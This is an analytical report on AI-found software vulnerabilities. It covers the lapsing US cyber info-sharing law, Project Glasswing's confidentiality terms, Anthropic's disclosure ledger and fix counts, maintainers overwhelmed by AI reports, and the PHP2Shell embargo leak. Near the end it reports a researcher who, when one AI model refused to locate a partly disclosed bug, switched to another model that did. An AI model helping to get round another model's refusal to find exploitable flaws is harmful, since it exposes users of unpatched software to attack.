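Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term and has since let it lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*). A funding bill renewed it until 30 September 2026, and a further stopgap extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), so its protections were still in force in early December. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend them for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs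 the committee responsible, will accept a long extension only if it limits officials' ability to press social media companies to restrict speech.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that the Act has "demonstrably strengthened" US defences. Thirty-five business groups, which represent companies that the Act protects from lawsuits, told Congress in November that AI is sharply shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack. They also said that the speed of information sharing depends on legal certainty.

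The lapses offer a rough test. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Both observations are plausible. Firms that already exchanged information every day had contracts and habits to rely on and could expect Congress to renew the law, and one proposed bill would have made the protection retroactive. Companies considering joining for the first time could easily wait, on their lawyers' advice. Six weeks is too short to show what permanent expiry would do, but the AIS figures suggest that legal protection isn't enough by itself, since the programme lost more than half its participants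 while the Act was fully in force.

The Act predates generative AI and does not mention it, but its definition of a threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities, so a company that shares an AI-found flaw for a defensive purpose has a good claim to protection. Daniel says the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but would like Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. According to Bureaucracy Times, a November 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, relayed experts' concern that uncertainty over liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools.

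The Act also does not change private contracts, so it does not protect a company that has signed a confidentiality agreement if the other party objects to the sharing.

### Project Glasswing's confidentiality terms

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to its Mythos model before others could use it. Partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan. In Anthropic's own testing, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Quartz reported that the programme's first terms required partners to keep their findings inside it. Under those terms, partners could report findings to Anthropic but not to the wider community of defenders, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

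Anthropic said that the partners had pushed for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about attracting attackers if their membership became public. Both worries are examples of Gal-Or and Ghose's leakage costs, but they deserve different treatment because secrecy about an unpatched flaw protects everyone who runs the software, while secrecy about membership protects only the member. Secrecy about membership also prevents customers from rewarding a company for taking part, which is the only thing that makes sharing profitable in Gal-Or and Ghose's model.

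In May 2026 Anthropic loosened its terms for Glasswing partners. They may now disclose their membership and share findings, tools, working practices and code with security teams elsewhere, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, though they must still follow the usual norms of coordinated disclosure. The change came amid pressure from lawmakers. Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks, and urged OpenAI and other competitors to take the same approach.

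The new terms remove a barrier to sharing, but each partner still decides for itself what to share. Gordon and colleagues' model would predict little sharing in these conditions, though the prediction depends on what a partner has found. A partner that finds a flaw in a library it builds into its own products has a selfish reason to tell the maintainer, because otherwise it must reapply its private fix to each new version, as Apple does with its altered copy of libxml2. The maintainer's fix then helps every other company that uses the library, even those that never see the report.

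Free riding is more likely at an earlier stage, because each company that ships a shared library has a reason to wait for another to pay for scanning it, check the results and help with the repair. A club could divide these libraries among its members, which would also reduce the duplicate reports that maintainers have been complaining about. Antitrust protection would be useful because competitors would be agreeing on how to divide the work.

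Sharing a flaw more widely before a fix exists raises the risk of a leak, which harms users as well as the sharer. The sharing models mostly count only the harm to the sharer. If each organisation that knows of a flaw has an independent 1% chance of leaking it before the patch, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten organisations and nearly 40% with fifty. Sending an unpatched flaw to a whole sector makes sense only if the recipients can act on it, such as by switching off the affected feature.

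Other products of an AI search are much safer to share. A partner could tell others which software it has scanned, which instructions gave fewer false alarms, and which findings a maintainer has examined and rejected. Rejected findings are of little use to attackers, and sharing them would keep other finders from reporting the same mistakes. The May terms allow this sharing, but it brings a company no public credit, so someone may have to pay for it or make it a condition of access to the model.

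### Requests from financial regulators

Bank supervisors took an interest in Glasswing early. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chief executives to a meeting to discuss what Mythos had found. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, asked for the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, to be briefed on flaws in the systems that financial firms depend on. The Next Web reported in May that Anthropic was preparing the briefing, and that regulators, most of whom were excluded from Glasswing, had been pressing privately for its findings to be shared more widely.

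Supervisors have a reasonable argument for being told about flaws in suppliers' products, because they could see, for example, that forty banks use the same supplier, while a bank that finds a flaw sees only its own exposure. For that purpose, supervisors would usually need only the name of the product, the severity of the flaw and the expected date of a fix. A leak of those facts would do less damage than a leak of the full report with its technical details.

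A bank may still hesitate to give its supervisor a list of its weaknesses. The 2015 Act limits how regulators can use shared information, which is meant to reduce that hesitation, but the limits bind American authorities and give a British or German bank no protection at home. A supervisor that wants early and candid reports may have to promise not to punish banks for flaws they report and are repairing. Without such a promise, banks have a reason to report late, much as listed companies can delay deciding that an incident is material.

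### Firms and projects outside the club

An ISAC usually admits any firm in its sector that is willing to pay, but Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners, most of which were large. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, large firms gain most from sharing, so a purely voluntary arrangement would probably have attracted a similar group. The Next Web reports critics' complaint that 40 to 50 organisations see what Mythos finds before everyone else, and argues that the May terms extend those organisations' advantage instead of ending it.

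For small firms, the harm depends on what software they run. A dental practice that uses Windows and a popular browser would have no use for Glasswing's findings, but it still benefits because Microsoft and Google fix the flaws and the updates install automatically. A regional bank with its own payment software, or a manufacturer running an obscure control system, gets no such benefit, since no partner has a reason to scan that code. Quartz reports that US banks with access to Mythos have passed findings on to community and regional banks, but a finding from a big bank's systems helps a small bank only if both use the same products.

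Small firms also depend more on free public information, and the US government now provides less of it. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was issuing fewer alerts and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology now adds explanations and context to only some published flaws. He attributed both changes to cuts in staff and money. An ISAC can fill part of the gap for firms that pay dues and have somebody to read its bulletins. Many small firms can do neither, and a public subsidy would help them more than it would help members of a group of technology companies.

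Partners may now write directly to volunteer maintainers, but an overstretched project such as libxml2 needs tested fixes and paid hours more than further reports. The May terms allow partners to share code as well as findings, but each partner decides whether to include a patch with a report.

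## Records of AI discovery programmes and accounts from maintainers

Anthropic gives its partners access to Mythos and also scans open-source software itself. In February 2026 it announced that its staff had found over 500 flaws with an earlier model, and since May it has published a running count of what happens to the results of its scans. By 2 November it had counted 37,966 suspected flaws. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, complained in June about gaps in this record, but also called Anthropic the first organisation to face the problem publicly enough for outsiders to examine.

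### From suspected flaw to patch

Anthropic (2026) gives a count for each stage between a model flagging a possible vulnerability and a maintainer fixing it. The definitions below also draw on the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Stage | Count on 2 November 2026 | What Anthropic counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that its models produced, before any triage |
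| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that outside security firms have checked |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Confirmed findings sent to maintainers |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings sent to maintainers without the outside check |
| Total reported | 5,087 | Both kinds of report, across 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer has responded to |
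| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws that maintainers have since fixed, whether or not they replied |

Anthropic's reports reach maintainers by two routes. On the slower route, one of six outside firms reproduces the finding, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends the rest straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers have asked for everything its models find. These unreviewed reports make up 63% of the total.

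Most findings have taken neither route. In November, about 28,000 candidates, three quarters of the total, were still waiting for a reviewer or a report. The firms had reviewed 5,008 findings by 26 August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). They reviewed about 1,400 more by 2 November, while the models added nearly 12,000 candidates. At that pace the firms would need almost four years to clear the November queue, even if the models found nothing else. Anthropic calls human triage "the rate limiting step".

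The firms had also confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had passed on to maintainers after review. Some of these will never need a report, because somebody had already reported the flaw or Anthropic had found it twice. But Anthropic says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 827 such flaws rated high or critical in May. A legal duty to tell the maintainer would apply most clearly to these flaws, since the finder knows they are real and nobody who could fix them has heard of them.

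Maintainers had answered 71% of the reports and fixed 12% of the flaws. The share fixed should rise, because many of the reports are recent. In September Garrity counted 2,096 reported findings in Anthropic's ledger, fewer than half the November number. In May Anthropic gave two other reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for the change with its own models, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they were overloaded.

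Anthropic also reported in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include the 75 bugs already patched, out of 530 serious ones reported by then, so it is a poor guide to how long the other 455 would take.

### What the 94% covers

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, which Anthropic calls the true positive rate, but they reviewed only 17% of the candidates. Anthropic sends the findings that look most serious for review first, so the rate might be lower for the rest. The rate also counts real bugs that were already known and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code that attackers can't normally reach. Anthropic says it learns the maintainer's view only after sending the report, and that the number of patches is a more reliable measure.

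In late August the confirmation rate was 91.4%, and VulnCheck questions how it could have risen while Anthropic was marking so many findings as duplicates or withdrawn. Between the two updates, the number of reviewed findings rose by 1,368 and the number of confirmed ones by 1,433. Even if the firms had confirmed every new finding they reviewed, 65 confirmations would be unexplained. Either somebody reversed earlier rejections or Anthropic removed rejected findings from the total, so the improvement didn't come only from the models getting better. Both could be honest corrections, and Anthropic says it did remove duplicates and some withdrawn findings from three other totals in November.

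The models also overstate how serious their findings are. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real and agreed with the high or critical rating for 1,094, or 62% of those assessed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a later comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The number of flaws covered by a reporting duty limited to serious ones would therefore depend heavily on who rates them.

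### The ledger of hashes

Anthropic's public ledger lists findings that the company has reported or plans to report, and had 7,349 entries in November. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters that a standard formula computes from a document. Changing one letter of the document gives a completely different hash. Nobody can work back from the hash to the text, so Anthropic can post the hash of a document describing an unfixed flaw without helping attackers.

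The hashed document contains the project's name, the location of the flaw, a description and the severity ratings at the time. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the discovery date, the ratings and a status to the entry. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic names the project and posts the document, so anyone can hash the text and check whether the result matches the published hash.

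A match proves that Anthropic had written exactly that description by the time the hash appeared in public, so it could not read about a flaw in somebody else's advisory and then claim to have found it months earlier, or rewrite a wrong description later. Outsiders can also use the dates to track Anthropic's 90-day deadline. In June, Garrity counted ten entries that had passed it with no details published. Garrity also compared the flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report to one in the encryption library OpenSSL. AISLE, another company that searches for flaws with AI, had found that flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

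Anthropic takes the "date committed" in its ledger from its own records, and warns that it can be earlier than the day the hash went online. It updates the ledger in occasional batches, so the date an outsider can prove may be weeks later than the stated one. Proving even that later date requires someone outside Anthropic to have saved a copy of the ledger at the time.

The hash cannot show that the flaw is real, or that the maintainer received a report. Anthropic decides which findings to list, and outsiders cannot use the ledger to find out what it left off. More than 30,000 candidates have no entry. Anthropic has also withdrawn 419 entries. If it withdraws an entry before revealing the details, outsiders see only the hash and the date, and never learn what the flaw was. Many withdrawals are probably routine, since editing a description produces a new hash and retires the old entry. There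 is no sign that Anthropic has used withdrawals to hide anything, but a less honest finder could withdraw an entry to keep a flaw for itself, and its ledger would look much the same.

According to Anthropic's glossary, the 1,654 entries marked as duplicates are findings that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If outsiders had already reported a flaw, Anthropic handles it differently, for example by withdrawing the entry. The jump in duplicates this autumn is therefore not evidence that other people had rediscovered the flaws, although VulnCheck supposed it was, and it is not comparable with the repeat reports to Samba.

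### 217, 442 and 629

In November, VulnCheck criticised Glasswing because its 37,966 findings over seven months had led to 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. Anthropic reports 629 fixes. Garrity counted 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far in 2026, and two of the 442 have been exploited. The figures of 217, 629 and 442 can all be correct because they measure different things.

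| Figure | Who compiled it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 217 | VulnCheck, from Anthropic's ledger | Entries with the status "fixed" |
| 442 | VulnCheck, from CVE records, advisories, Linux kernel changes and the ledger | CVE numbers that credit Anthropic |
| 629 | Anthropic | Reported flaws that maintainers have since patched |

Cornelißen checked VulnCheck's figures against the dashboard and reports that the 217 are part of the 629. Anthropic's glossary doesn't define "fixed", but delay is the most likely reason for the other 412. Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details, and the ledger probably shows a flaw as fixed only after that.

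The count of 442 can't be converted into a number of fixes, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without requesting a CVE number, and one finding can get two numbers, as a FreeBSD operating system flaw did. Anthropic counts only 230 CVE records for the findings in its ledger, plus 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices that maintainers publish through the code-hosting site. At least part of the gap between 230 and 442 comes from CVE numbers missing from the ledger. In June Garrity found that it listed them for only 14 of its 27 fixed flaws, although all 27 had one.

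VulnCheck's ratio divides 217 fixes by 37,966 findings, which gives 0.6%. Maintainers could not have fixed most of those findings, because nobody had told them. Dividing 629 by the 5,087 reported flaws gives 12%, which is a fairer measure of how maintainers are coping, though about seven in eight reported flaws are still open. VulnCheck's ratio is more useful as a measure of the whole programme, because for users a real flaw is unfixed whether it is in Anthropic's queue or a maintainer's inbox.

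The two exploited flaws were in Ghost, a publishing platform, and Rejetto HTTP File Server. VulnCheck takes the small number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but a programme that reports flaws privately and publishes them after the fix should produce few exploited ones if it works. When Garrity's list had 300 entries, 180 were rated high or critical, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

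VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it benefits when readers conclude that raw discovery counts are a poor guide to which flaws matter. Cornelißen found VulnCheck's individual numbers correct and thinks this commercial interest explains the sharp tone. Cornelißen also has an interest, as the operator of a smaller AI bug-finding project that checks every finding before reporting it.

### OSS Scanner

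On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers bypass the company's review queue. Projects that sign up get free, periodic scans by Anthropic's strongest models. The idea comes from OSS-Fuzz, Google's long-running service that automatically tests open-source programs by feeding them unexpected input. OSS Scanner's reports go straight to the maintainers, "fully model-generated, without human review or triage". Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, remarks that this solves Anthropic's problem, and that whether it solves the maintainers' problem depends on how much time they have.

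Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as built for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service accepts established projects that many others depend on, which would include libxml2, but it is not intended for overstretched volunteers.

Maintainers had already wasted some effort on unreviewed reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by the time Anthropic launched the scanner, it had sent nearly 5,000 of them to projects that asked for findings in bulk. By 2 November the dashboard's count of direct reports was 3,225, because Anthropic had discovered that many were duplicates of its other findings and stopped counting them. Perhaps a third of the unreviewed reports were therefore repeats or withdrawn claims.

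### curl

curl has the best-documented experience of receiving AI reports. It started paying for vulnerability reports in 2019 and by mid-2025 had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws. Then the quality fell. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were slop, meaning plausible-looking AI text with nothing behind it, and that only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

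The project ended its rewards on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne, which had handled its reports. It hoped that removing the payments would stop the junk reports. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reports that the project returned to HackerOne a month later, because reporting by email and through GitHub had worked less well than expected, but did not bring back the payments.

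By October 2026 the slop had largely gone, but the workload remained. In the slides from his talk that month, Stenberg describes reports that are numerous, polished and technically correct, but often wrong about whether a bug matters for security. Several people run the same tools and report the same things, and new findings tend to be less serious. Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones, since a maintainer can't dismiss them at a glance. Once somebody has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. Ending the rewards may have removed one reason to send junk, but it couldn't change how easy it had become to produce a competent report.

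Stenberg also quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each, not including the cost of fixing anything, would cost the receiver $128,000 in staff time, about 400 times what the finder paid for the scan.

The curl findings from Anthropic's models fit Stenberg's description. According to Cornelißen, Stenberg wrote in May that after hours of checking, only one of five supposedly "confirmed" Mythos findings proved to be a flaw, and its severity was low. Poireault writes that curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic by 6 November. VulnCheck, which attributes the reports to OSS Scanner, says curl had published 34 of them. Of those 34, the curl team had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and was still assessing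 nine.

curl accepted about a quarter of the reports it had ruled on, while the outside firms confirm 94%. Much of the difference arises because the firms decide whether a finding is real, while curl's maintainers decide whether it is a security problem in the way people use curl. Many of the 19 may still be ordinary bugs worth fixing. No human had screened the scanner's reports, and curl is also one of the most heavily examined programs in the world, so the easy flaws are long gone. A less-studied project might confirm more.

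If each report took four hours, a low estimate by Stenberg's account, the team spent 100 hours ruling on the 25 reports and found six minor flaws, or about 17 hours per flaw. On 26 October, curl began requiring finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

### Other projects on the receiving end

In March Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that a popular project would normally get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, but that some were now getting hundreds at once. He added that many reporters lacked the knowledge to answer a maintainer's follow-up questions (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). When a reporter can't answer, the maintainer has to redo the investigation. A maintainer of Node.js, which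 runs JavaScript outside the browser, writes in the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland that they give a report much more attention once they realise a human is behind it.

Stenberg's slides name about thirty projects in the same position, from the Linux kernel and Firefox to small libraries. The CVE catalogue had 88,601 entries for 2026 by 29 October, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* notes that mostly unpaid volunteers handle those affecting open-source projects. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) reports that more projects on GitHub are opening a private channel for reports and that researchers are using it at record scale.

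Companies with paid staff are also under pressure. In July GitHub, which Microsoft owns, split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Companies and volunteers can both choose whose reports to read first, but volunteers can't hire more readers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, says in ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* that grant funding alone won't solve the problem, and that security teams need people to help them with triage.

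### Reports that arrive with a fix

GitHub and Microsoft tried giving maintainers fixes along with bug reports in a pilot they announced in November, codenamed MDASH. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six projects. According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then reproduced each remaining problem by hand and worked out a specific fix before the maintainers heard about it.

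The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. By 15 November their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that checked reports with suggested fixes were much faster to handle. A Netty maintainer said that repair was now the hard part and depended entirely on maintainers' limited time. This differs from Stenberg's experience at curl, where assessment is slow and fixes are quick, probably because the pilot's researchers had already done the assessment.

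The manual checking took about two days per project. That is 12 researcher-days for 99 reports if one researcher worked at a time, or 84 if all seven worked together. Microsoft could staff either, but a programme with 28,000 candidates would need far more people, or models that can reject most false findings without human help.

| Programme | Flaws reported | Fixed | Share fixed | Checked by people first? |
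|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scanning | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 37% of reports |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 | 55 | 56% | Yes |
| Microsoft's Linux kernel work | 59 | 38 | 64% | Yes |
| Cornelißen's KIberschutz | 120 | about 96 | 80% | Yes |

The kernel figures come from *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026), which describes another use of the MDASH system. The 59 reports led to 38 fixes but only 33 CVE numbers, so even in a well-run project, CVE counts do not measure the number of fixes.

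The programmes with checked reports have much higher fix rates, but the comparison overstates their advantage. They are small, and the pilot's six projects all came from a GitHub fund that supports open-source security, so they had more help than most. The rates also depend on what counts as a fix. Anthropic's dashboard describes "patched" as a fix that maintainers have created and released, while its glossary requires only that a patch has landed in the code. If only released fixes count, the pilot's rate falls from 56% to 14%, close to Anthropic's.

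The number of reports per project doesn't explain the gap. Anthropic's reports average about seven per project and the pilot's about 16. Some projects received hundreds, but the averages suggest that what comes with a report matters at least as much as the number of reports.

Other finders have tried to reduce the burden on maintainers in different ways. One independent researcher has confirmed more than 575 bugs in compiled add-ons for the Python language. In *Systematically finding bugs in Python C extensions (575+ confirmed so far)*, the researcher compares the results to lists of petty crimes, from which maintainers choose what to pursue. This works when the bugs are minor, because ignoring them does little harm. Red Hat, the IBM subsidiary that sells a version of Linux, counts repairs instead of findings. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault,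 2026) reports that the project had fixed 400 open-source flaws by early October. A distributor's repair helps everyone only if the original project adopts it, as Apple's private changes to libxml2 showed.

### Proprietary software

Anyone can look for the fix in open-source code, but Glasswing's partners have mostly searched their own products. The Hacker News reports that, according to Anthropic, the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own open-source scanning found another 5,500 up to October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some of them, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

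The open-source findings are therefore about 4% of the verified total, or below 1% if Anthropic's larger estimate is right. They have a dashboard and a public ledger, both checked by a critic, while the rest have no public ledger. Cornelißen points out that when a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and patches it quietly, nothing appears in Anthropic's records.

A few partners have published totals. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, which is open source but has paid staff. Stenberg's slides list similar jumps among vendors in the spring, including 127 fixes in Google's Chrome browser, up from 30, and at least 450 at Oracle. These figures show that companies are repairing many flaws, but not what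 share of the known flaws they have repaired or how long the repairs took.

Companies probably patch faster than open-source maintainers. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool for business customers, companies used Claude to patch over 2,100 flaws, while open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the serious ones that Anthropic had reported to them. The counts cover different periods and severities, but Anthropic's explanation, that the businesses were fixing their own code and did not have to persuade a volunteer, is sensible. Few of the companies' repairs are likely to appear in public records. A company that fixes software on its own servers has little reason to request a CVE number, because its customers have nothing to install.

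Compliance with a reporting duty is hard to measure when vendors find flaws in their own products. Suppose a law gave every vendor and maintainer 90 days to fix a serious flaw. For an open-source project, an outsider could largely check compliance from the finder's ledger, the advisory and the public change to the code. When a vendor finds its own flaw, the report is an internal ticket. The outsider sees at most the patch and can't tell whether the repair took two days or two years.

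Counts of published flaws are misleading for vendors, as they are for open-source projects. Suppose two vendors each find 1,000 flaws in their products. One fixes 900 and publishes a CVE entry for each, while the other fixes and publishes 100. The first vendor looks nine times worse by the public count, although the second has left nine times as many flaws open.

A compliance rate calculated from public records would also disadvantage volunteers most, because their projects would supply most of the data and visible failures while vendors' missed deadlines stayed in private ticketing systems. A fair comparison would need the vendors' internal totals and discovery dates, which they have no reason to publish unless required to. Vendors could post hashes of their own findings, as Anthropic does, which would make the dates harder to falsify. But each vendor would still choose which findings to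 post, so a regulator would have to inspect the internal records to find the rest.

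## Case reports of broken embargoes and the deadlines finders now set

A private report protects users only if the flaw stays private until a fix is ready. In 2026 several embargoes broke early, and in November Google Project Zero and Anthropic both shortened the time they will keep a reported flaw secret. The best-documented case involves PHP, an open-source language that runs a large share of the world's websites.

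### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is the popular name for two critical flaws that could, under the right conditions, let a stranger run code on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of them back to 2024. The Foundation, which pays developers to work on the language, had arranged PHP's first outside security audit in years, and a developer fixing one of the audit's findings noticed signs of a deeper problem. Nobody knew of a practical way to attack it. The security team drafted several fixes, but each would have broken existing software, created new ways to crash a server or forced changes on many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making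 and its lack of people.

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source software. On 11 August Calif reported an attack with the same root cause as the 2024 problem, and OpenAI reported that cause the same day. The cloud security company Wiz made its discovery on 19 August and reported it on 24 August, according to a timeline that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduces.

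Three groups therefore reported the same problem within two weeks, after two years in which it had led to no known attack. This supports the finders' belief that AI makes rediscovery common, although the groups had a tool in common. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Wiz used the same model alongside one of Google's. The Foundation had also arranged a scan of PHP with Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year, but does not credit that scan with revealing the danger. An attacker without the right model might also have missed it.

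The Foundation says fixing the flaw was its security staff's top priority from 11 August. According to Wiz's timeline, PHP did not acknowledge Wiz's reports or start a coordinated fix until 21 September, four weeks after Wiz sent them. Both accounts could be right if the team was already busy with Calif's report and slow to answer Wiz.

The PHP team planned to release the fix on 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online with a wrong release time and an inflated severity score, but no technical details. In response, the team published its advance notice at 19:30 and moved the release to 21 October. The notice did not describe the flaws or list the affected versions. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, quotes the team as reserving the right to release sooner if details became public or attacks began.

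Around 20:00, five hours after the first leak, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working against several targets. Calif, one of the firms that had reported the flaws, deleted the video, but copies spread. The Foundation, in a passage Willison quotes, says the video helped other people develop attack code faster. The video did more harm than the first leak, which had revealed little beyond the existence of two serious flaws.

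PHP released the fixes on 21 October. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) reports that Daniel Scherzer, whom the Foundation had hired the month before, pushed the changes at 6:30 in the morning on four hours of sleep, and that European governments took servers offline. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reports that Japanese banks also went offline. The broken embargo therefore disrupted PHP users even where nobody attacked them.

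By 22 October the network company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Within days SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers. On 28 October Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network with ties to the US government. The known damage is serious for those victims but far smaller than the warnings suggested. Closing sites and patching overnight may have limited it, or the flaws may have been hard to use.

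In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, three days before the leak. If the date is right, somebody outside the embargo already had the flaw, through independent discovery or an earlier, unnoticed leak. The apparent attacks may also be a false match in old traffic, as some of the early sightings in the honeypot study may have been. Arghire dates the start of mass activity to shortly after the patches. The video had appeared less than a day earlier, so nobody can say how much attackers learned from the video and how much from the patches.

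Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that another serious PHP flaw became public two days after the October release and took about four weeks to fix. According to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, PHP fixed seven critical flaws on 19 November, one of which existed because an October fix had been incomplete. That October fix had followed 71 days of private work. The flaw disclosed in October was fixed much faster, but it was probably easier to fix, and attackers could read about it for the whole four weeks.

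### Repairs that gave the flaw away

PHP kept its fix private until the release. Two months earlier, The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) had advised other projects to do the same, warning that a publicly visible change with a revealing title "is the disclosure". Some projects still make their fixes in public and hope nobody works out what the changes are for.

The Linux kernel's networking developers often fix security flaws in the open without mentioning their importance. Shortly after a kernel flaw called Copy Fail became public in 2026, a researcher told a closed list of Linux security engineers about a serious problem and fixed it this way. Someone outside the list noticed the change, worked out why it mattered and said so publicly. The engineers then treated the embargo as over. It had kept only the importance of the change secret, which a competent reader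 could work out from the public code.

AI agents may now read public security patches automatically. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, helps maintain the OCaml programming language, whose developers shared a security patch related to the web library cohttp for discussion. Discussion normally takes a few days, and Madhavapeddy considers a release within a week or two reasonable. Willison quotes him as writing that his own website was receiving probes for that kind of flaw "within about ten minutes". Madhavapeddy concluded that automated watchers were following public repositories.

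The ten-minute interval is weaker evidence than it seems, because automated scanners try common attacks on every website all day. If a site received ten such probes a day at random times, the chance of at least one in any given ten minutes would be about 7%, and with fifty a day, nearly 30%. The site's ordinary traffic would show how unusual the probes were.

Madhavapeddy's own test is better evidence. He found that coding agents could locate a bug from slight hints. When Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one company's safeguards did little to protect a partly disclosed flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his remedy of patching and releasing faster.

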